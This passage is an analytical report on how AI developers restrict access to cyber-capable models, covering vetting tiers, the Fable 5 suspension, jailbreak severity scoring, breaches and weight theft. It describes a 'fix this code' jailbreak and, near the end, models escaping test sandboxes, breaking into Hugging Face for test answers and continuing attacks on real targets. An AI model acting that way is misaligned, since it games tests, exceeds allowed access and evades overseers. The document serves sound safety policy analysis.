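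Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to its Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. The public model therefore has the restricted capabilities, with classifiers to block them. Under the April arrangement, outsiders could not have used a jailbreak because they had no access to the model. Since June, a universal jailbreak for Fable could give the public roughly what Mythos users have, so Anthropic again needs to detect one and respond in time. Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can stop them before people use them at scale.

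Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The case for vetting rests mainly on the second group, which Anthropic calls high-risk dual use. This includes penetration testing, in which someone breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The classifiers can't tell from the text alone whether such a request comes from a hired tester or a criminal. Anthropic said it expected to block these requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

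### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security teams use its less capable models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and new models as they appear.

The first tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), eligible applicants include security teams protecting their own systems, maintainers of open-source software, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks. It is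 open only to organisations, and a review can take a few weeks.

The most permissive tier, Specialized Access, is for a small number of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank networks. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for the models they already use. This avoids interrupting their work, but their access continues to depend on the original vetting.

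Anthropic tested how much the tiers matter by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the model succeeded in the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34. That 68% success rate is almost the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. For customers with Red Team Access, the classifiers offer little protection on tasks like these, so Anthropic has to rely on its vetting and monitoring.

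Anthropic therefore collects more data from these users. In June it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on Mythos-class models, which gives it time to look for jailbreaks spread over many requests. It also plans a system that lets companies store the data themselves while Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on it. Until that is available, some approved customers can keep their existing arrangement, under which Anthropic retains none of their data. If one of them misused the model, Anthropic would have much less data to investigate.

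The public version has become less restrictive too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same split and refers biomedical researchers to a separate verification programme. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, it has reduced the burden on legitimate users without increasing the risk, but the drop in blocked requests alone can't confirm this.

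### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It later added tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders. The programme now has two tiers, Blue and Red, and is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products.

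Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue. Red is for approved organisations, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions for individuals. OpenAI asks applicants about their security work and how they plan to use the models, and says that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. At the end of November 2026, the tiers gave access to these models:

| Model | Everyone else | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
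|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

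A cautious start can last for months, as it did with Astra. On September 1, OpenAI said a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. Nearly three months later, most Blue users still had Astra only with its standard safeguards. OpenAI said it was working to change this and suggested they use GPT-6 Sol or Luna in the meantime. Blue users could get fewer refusals on Astra only if they belonged to an organisation with Red approval.

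The table also contains both kinds of restriction. The public can use Astra but not with reduced refusals, and a universal jailbreak would get around that limit. It would not give anyone access to GPT-6 Cyber, which the public cannot use at all. How much protection this adds depends on what GPT-6 Cyber can do that a jailbroken Astra can't.

Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from internet addresses on an agreed list, which makes a stolen access key less useful. Across Daybreak, reduced refusals are off by default, and customers may not pass their access on to others. When an organisation changes a project's Daybreak settings, they take effect within about 15 minutes. This suggests that cutting off one customer can be fast, and that most of the time would be spent deciding whether to do it.

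Google also began with restricted access for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, 2026.

### What vetting can establish

To get Daybreak Blue, individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the person signing in is the account holder. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID and that existing members have until September 1, 2026 to get a key. OpenAI's help page later gave the deadline as October 1.

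The ID check makes it harder for a banned person to return under another name, and the key makes it harder for a criminal to take over a researcher's account. Neither shows what the researcher intends to do. A record of reporting vulnerabilities, which Anthropic requires from individual researchers, is better evidence of intent because it takes a long time to build. But requiring one also excludes honest newcomers.

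Errors also affect legitimate users. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts, and told their owners to apply again. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check but still being refused. Anthropic's programme had verified the same person immediately. This is a single anecdote, but according to OpenAI's help page, its support staff can't overturn a verification decision. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, so legitimate defenders can be excluded because of where they live.

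OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse. A safety case would need to state what share of misuse attempts they prevent. In the invented example, vetting had to exclude roughly three-quarters of attempts. A developer claiming that figure would have to test it, perhaps by paying people to apply under false pretences and counting how many got in. The developer could not use its overall rejection rate instead, because most of the rejected applicants could be honest people whose documents failed a check.

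### The dispute over defenders

The argument for narrow access is that it gives a few organisations time to repair the most widely used software before attackers have an equally good model, which benefits everyone who uses that software. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic found another 5,500 by October. Assessors have so far rated more than 33,000 of them critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times greater, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners.

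Finding a vulnerability makes users safer only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws had become the slow part. More people looking for flaws would not speed this up much unless they could also repair them.

A published fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows vulnerability. Organisations often take days or weeks to install updates, so a criminal with the same model would have plenty of time to attack them. This is a strong reason to restrict the writing of exploits, even if the ability to find flaws becomes widely available.

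Chris Boehm, field technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, argued for broad access when Anthropic released Fable 5. He told Help Net Security that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". In his view, defenders can match attackers' speed only if every defender can use the model on their own systems. Small companies and volunteer maintainers also have flaws in their software, and a narrow programme may never reach them.

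Anthropic agrees with much of this. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. By that forecast, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. After that, withholding the tools from smaller defenders would leave them exposed and do little to keep similar capabilities from attackers.

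The two sides disagree more about exploits than about patches. Products like Claude Security can deliver fixes to many customers without giving them a general attack tool. This doesn't help penetration testers who need to show that an attack works, so they must still either be vetted or go without such a tool.

A safety case could in principle count the benefit to defenders, since attacks they prevent with the model should lower the uplift. The equations in the example safety case cover only the model's help to attackers. A developer that counted the benefit to defenders would need evidence of attacks prevented, and would have to recognise that withdrawing the model in an emergency also takes it away from defenders. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, its Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first restored only to a set of US organisations.

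## Carrying out a restriction: written commitments and the Fable 5 suspension

A developer can prepare several ways to restrict access and still fail to use any of them in time. In the example safety case, claim C2.1 depends on the hypothetical developer's promise to act within a month. Real developers' published policies for dangerous models are more specific about releasing a model than about withdrawing one. The clearest evidence of how a withdrawal works comes from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release.

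### What developers have promised in writing

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its obligations under Californian and EU law. It covers severe harms, such as a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If the residual risk is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

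A list of such conditions could work as triggers, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to restrict access when one occurs. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to reassess a model's risk if its reasons for accepting the risk have been "materially undermined", and then to update its report on the model as appropriate. It also considers updating the report every six months, but can skip this if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

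When something goes wrong after release, response teams investigate and "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". That could include withdrawing the model, but OpenAI gives no deadline for it. The only deadlines in this part of the framework are the legal ones for reporting incidents to the authorities. The framework also doesn't name anyone who can order a withdrawal. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its older Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions.

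Anthropic once made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force since February 24, dropped this unilateral commitment. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following"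 the recommendations unilaterally. An appendix contains further commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the recommendations call for strong restrictions on the model's behaviour or measures for "quickly detecting and acting on" violations, but they don't define "quickly". According to its list of policy updates, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it. That freedom supports a safety case much less than a commitment would, because a reviewer can't predict whether the company would pause if doing so were expensive.

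The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels, and an internal governance body must approve the case. DeepMind promises to keep the safety case up to date after release but sets no time limit for restricting a model whose safety case has failed. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about withdrawal. Companies that sign it agree to keep the risk acceptable, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, but no fixed deadline for restricting the model. A company could therefore report an incident on time and leave the model running while deciding what to do.

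OpenAI's framework, DeepMind's framework and the EU code contain no equivalent to the one-month deadline in the example safety case. A developer making claim C2.1 would have to set its own deadline, name the person who enforces it, and define what counts as identifying the danger.

### Amazon's report and the government's order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

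By Thursday, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her findings. The researchers had asked Fable to review code with known vulnerabilities for security issues. It refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote patches. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

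The government learned of this partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that Politico's source gave a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

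The two sides also disagree about what happened next. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". According to Fortune (2026), administration adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted reluctantly.

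At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department. The order required the company to get government approval before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and switched both models off for everyone that evening.

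Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26, the government allowed the company to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier aimed at the method described in Amazon's report.

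### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had used the same method, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that nobody from the White House had raised this with it.

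The government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release.

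Anthropic argued that Amazon had found only a narrow bypass. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration the company had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests.

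About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook. They said that defenders already used other models, including open-source ones, for this kind of work, and that taking the best tools away from them was dangerous. Moussouris thought the bypass was not a failure of the safeguards, because defenders need a model that fixes code.

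Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument and chose Moussouris as its reviewer. But Anthropic's main factual claim is easier to check than most in the dispute, because anyone with Amazon's report can give the same code to older models. If the claim is correct, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. No developer can currently meet that condition, so a restriction that ended only when the developer met it would in effect be permanent.

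### Speed, precision and cost

The suspension took much less time to impose than to lift:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From Bessent hearing of the bypass to users losing Fable 5 | About a day |
| From the government's 1 p.m. demand to users losing Fable 5 | About 9 hours |
| From the written order to users losing Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| From the withdrawal to the government's approval of Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | 14 days |
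| From the withdrawal to the worldwide return of Fable 5 | 19 days |

Carrying out the withdrawal took less than 1% of a month, so a developer with a month to respond could spend nearly all of it finding a repair and making a decision. This is the most useful number in the episode for a safety case because it comes from a real service with, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of users.

The timing condition also includes detection, and the Fable 5 suspension gives little assurance that detection would be fast enough. Friendly researchers found the bypass within days and reported it. An attacker would have kept it secret, so the time from discovery to withdrawal could have been much longer.

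The restriction left other Claude models online, so most customers still had a model to use. The order was directed at foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic didn't have the information to tell them apart. A developer can restrict access by nationality, profession or employer only if it has checked these things beforehand. When the government approved access for a list of US organisations, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to them because it knew who they were. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had acted quickly some weeks earlier when the government asked it to cut off a single telecommunications company's access to Mythos.

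The scope of the order puzzled even some supporters of export controls on AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called it "not well thought-out", noting that it stopped Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing their research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. A restriction meant to reduce misuse could therefore slow the people who repair the safeguards.

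Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm from the suspension. For 19 days, customers were without the model and defenders had to use weaker tools. Some of the harm continued after the suspension ended, because the new classifier interrupts more harmless work. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the bypass would weaken the model for defence. She had also said that nobody could meaningfully fix it. That seems too strong given how well the classifier blocks the specific technique, though Anthropic has not shown that it blocks every rewording.

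Anthropic can train and evaluate a new classifier within hours, so outside testing and negotiation probably took up most of the 19 days. Nobody had agreed beforehand on what would end the suspension. A manager who expects a withdrawal to last for weeks will hesitate to order one, even if the first few hours would cause little disruption. A written commitment could reduce this problem by stating which tests the model must pass before it returns and who judges the results.

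### Who made the decision

The Fable 5 suspension is not direct evidence that a developer will restrict access when its own evaluations require it. Anthropic acted because the government ordered it to, in a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to the government, the company had already turned down a request to withdraw the model voluntarily.

When Anthropic refused, it believed it was dealing with a narrow bypass, and patching one without withdrawing the model is a reasonable policy. The company said that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it would also keep a model online after someone found a universal jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing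 the problem or pausing access. The underlying difficulty is that Anthropic was judging the severity of a failure in its own product, three days after launch, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

A safety case could not rely much on government intervention as a further fallback control. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground", because it relied on powers that were never designed for AI systems people use over the internet. A court might therefore block a similar order in a real emergency.

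Officials might also act for the wrong reasons. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or was an extreme form of national security policy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If even someone with his experience can't tell, a developer can't predict which failures would lead to an order.

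Anthropic does not object to governments having this power, but it wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. When the controls ended, it promised to give designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Both commitments should help the two sides start from the same evidence next time. The US government has also used less formal pressure. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

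### Could a severity rating trigger a restriction?

The dispute led Anthropic to propose a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act, and developers had no agreed standard for deciding which findings to treat as urgent. The scale's five levels are informational, low, medium, high and critical. Assessors score a jailbreak separately on capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then add the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain over existing tools is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak as informational. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Discoverability scores highest if the method is public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or if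 a trusted person has reported it and kept it secret.

Amazon's bypass shows why the scoring begins with capability gain. The method would score highly for discoverability, because the press covered it, and probably for ease of use, because anyone could type "fix this code". But if weaker models give the same help, the capability gain is zero and the method is rated informational, regardless of public attention.

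The scale might still not have resolved the dispute, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about the capability gain itself. They would have needed an assessor they both trusted to run the comparison. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation might have been suitable, because its researchers later tested Fable's safeguards.

So far, Anthropic has attached a specific response only to the most severe jailbreaks. Once it has confirmed the severity, it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations". Its example of such a jailbreak is one that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer working to a crossing time would have to act much sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether these mitigations would include restricting access, so the promise could mean only a faster patch.

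The scoring rules create another problem for a trigger. Anthropic adds the four scores together, so a jailbreak can get a lower rating for being hard to find. This makes sense when deciding which of many reports to deal with first, but it is less helpful for a safety case, because a universal jailbreak that took months to find could also stay hidden for months if an attacker found it.

The same jailbreak also scores lower as competing models improve, even if it gives attackers as much help as before. Developers sometimes use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the trigger from changing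 as other models improve, but it counts help that attackers could now get from another company, so a developer could withdraw a model without making anyone safer.

A developer could still build a trigger around the scale. A high rating might start the response deadline, and a critical rating might send every request to a weaker model until the developer had a tested fix. The developer would also need a rule for universal jailbreaks with no quick fix, whatever their total score. Anthropic already lists the lack of a near-term fix as a reason to raise a rating, and this condition comes closest to the worst-case assumption in the example safety case. The rating would need its own time limit, or an argument about the score could use up the time meant for the response. Because the scale covers only cybersecurity, the developer would need a separate one for biological and chemical weapons.

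### Decisions not to release a model

Developers have been more willing to hold back a new model than to withdraw one that people already use. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

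OpenAI based the Astra decision on its own tests, which is closer to what claim C2.1 describes than anything that happened to Fable 5. OpenAI's framework also covers this kind of decision best, because its rule against deploying a model with unacceptable risk applies before release. But the tests concerned a model exceeding its instructions, whereas the example safety case is about customers misusing a model that follows their instructions.

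Shelving a model is also easier than withdrawing one. No customer had built a product on GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public could still use GPT-6 Astra. The gap was short, because by the end of November OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with its standard safeguards. The company lost some time and revenue, but it did not have to suddenly cut off a service that customers such as hospitals or banks were using.

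The missed release date also put no pressure on OpenAI to act quickly. When a developer holds back a model, the model's risk to the public does not rise, and the developer can take as long as it likes to test it. After a universal jailbreak on a public model, risk rises while managers deliberate. A record of cautious releases shows that a company is willing to give up some revenue for safety, but a reviewer assessing claim C2.1 would learn more from a single case in which the company withdrew a popular model based on its own evidence, with a record of how long each step took.

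## How restricted access is breached, bypassed or made irrelevant

A developer can restrict access to a model in time and still fail to limit the harm. A restriction works only if unapproved users can't get in and don't have the weights. It also assumes that the danger comes from customers, not from the developer's own use of the model, and that attackers can't get similar help elsewhere. Each of these assumptions came into question in 2026, beginning on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

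### The Mythos Preview breach

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it would give only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, under Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents it had seen and on one person who asked not to be named. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

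Anthropic confirmed much less. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access through one of the outside vendors that help it develop models. It had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's environment.

Bloomberg reported the other details. The group used a Discord channel devoted to finding out about unreleased models, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that their guess drew on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

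Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the group gave the model only simple tasks, such as creating websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks. Monitoring for dangerous requests can't detect this kind of unauthorized use.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one of its periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose, describes what may be the same breach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two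 of them. Nobody took weights or customer data.

The month, the model, the two weeks and the involvement of contractors match Bloomberg's story. But Bloomberg described a guessed address and a group that included some outsiders, so the two accounts may concern different events.

Anthropic learned of the breach from a tip, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. If the contractors had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks by then, detection took more than 200 times as long as the response. With the 19-day crossing time in the invented example, a developer that took two weeks to detect a breach would have had five days left.

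On this route, Mythos Preview also ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A single flaw therefore let the contractors bypass both the access restriction and one of the main safeguards, which is a common-cause failure.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from how easily the Discord group got in.

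### Contractors, stolen accounts and resale

The August Risk Report also disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so nobody could review suspicious conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

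Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that little harm resulted, provided Sonnet 5 could recognise disguised requests, but it is not evidence that the vetting worked. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

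Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February 2026, did not cover these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low, and says other such gaps are more likely than it had thought. A developer that counts only its customers when working out who can reach a model could miss tens of thousands of people.

Someone else may be using a carefully vetted customer's account. According to a commentary on the Risk Report at ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key to attack its owner, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. OpenAI's list of agreed internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would not stop a thief already inside the customer's network.

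Resale is harder to detect because the account holder cooperates and so won't report it. OpenAI's ban on passing on Daybreak access works only if the company notices when someone breaks it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people try to misuse Claude and that Anthropic catches some of them. Since the report includes only activity the company found, a reviewer can't use it to estimate how much misuse went undetected.

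### Theft of the weights

A developer can't switch off a stolen copy of a model or ban its users, just as it can't with published weights, so no response deadline is short enough. Withdrawing the model after a theft could increase the danger, since defenders would lose it while the thief kept it.

The effect on risk depends on what the thief does with the weights. A government that stole them would probably keep them secret, so the novices in the example safety case would gain nothing. If the thief posted them online, any novice with suitable hardware could run the unsafeguarded model. In the invented example, uplift would then rise towards 0.73 whatever the developer did.

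Two groups of friendly researchers got into the leading companies' internal systems in 2026. One was Cathedral, a startup that does cyber work for the US government. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to break into Anthropic and failed, and that its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies. Anthropic said Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but no source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

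Cathedral claims to have found more, including internal Slack conversations about advanced models, according to Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed this. The same article, citing the Washington Post, says that researchers from Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's internal systems in July through flaws in its developer community and received a reward for it.

These tests show that a capable attacker can get into the office systems of a leading AI company. A safety case would also need to establish whether the attacker could then reach the weights, and a break-in that stopped at the sales software doesn't show this either way. An intruder who can read staff messages might at least learn who works with the weights and try to impersonate or bribe them.

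Employees could also steal weights. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes a hypothetical case in which a malicious insider uses an AI model to hand that model's weights to a foreign government. Big Bang News mentions an FBI investigation of an engineer accused of secretly recording internal meetings at OpenAI, though the accusation does not involve weights.

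Protecting weights may become harder as models get better at hacking. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites a US official who said the model found the vulnerabilities during tests on classified networks. Senator Mark Warner had earlier made a stronger claim, which he had heard from the head of the National Security Agency, that the model broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours. The agency declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* points out that the break-ins took place during an authorised exercise. Even if only the official's more modest account is right, an AI company should not assume that its own network would withstand an attacker with a similar model.

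### Models used inside the company

Restricting customer access does not reduce the risks from a developer's own use of a model. In April 2026, when the public could not use Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as "used heavily within Anthropic" for coding, generating data and other tasks. The August Risk Report also mentions Model 2, an internal system that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic has no plans to release. Although customers cannot misuse Model 2, staff could, and the model could also cause harm on its own.

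OpenAI had an incident of the latter kind in July 2026, while testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI had deliberately left the models' safeguards off, and they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which held the answers to the test. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. No customer was involved, so withdrawing every public model the day before would not have prevented the attack.

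After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins at real organisations, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error at a testing partner had left a connection open. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In one case, however, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was probably real and continued. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations, uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

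Outside evaluators can have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of AISI's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its cyber safeguards were again off. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own in September.

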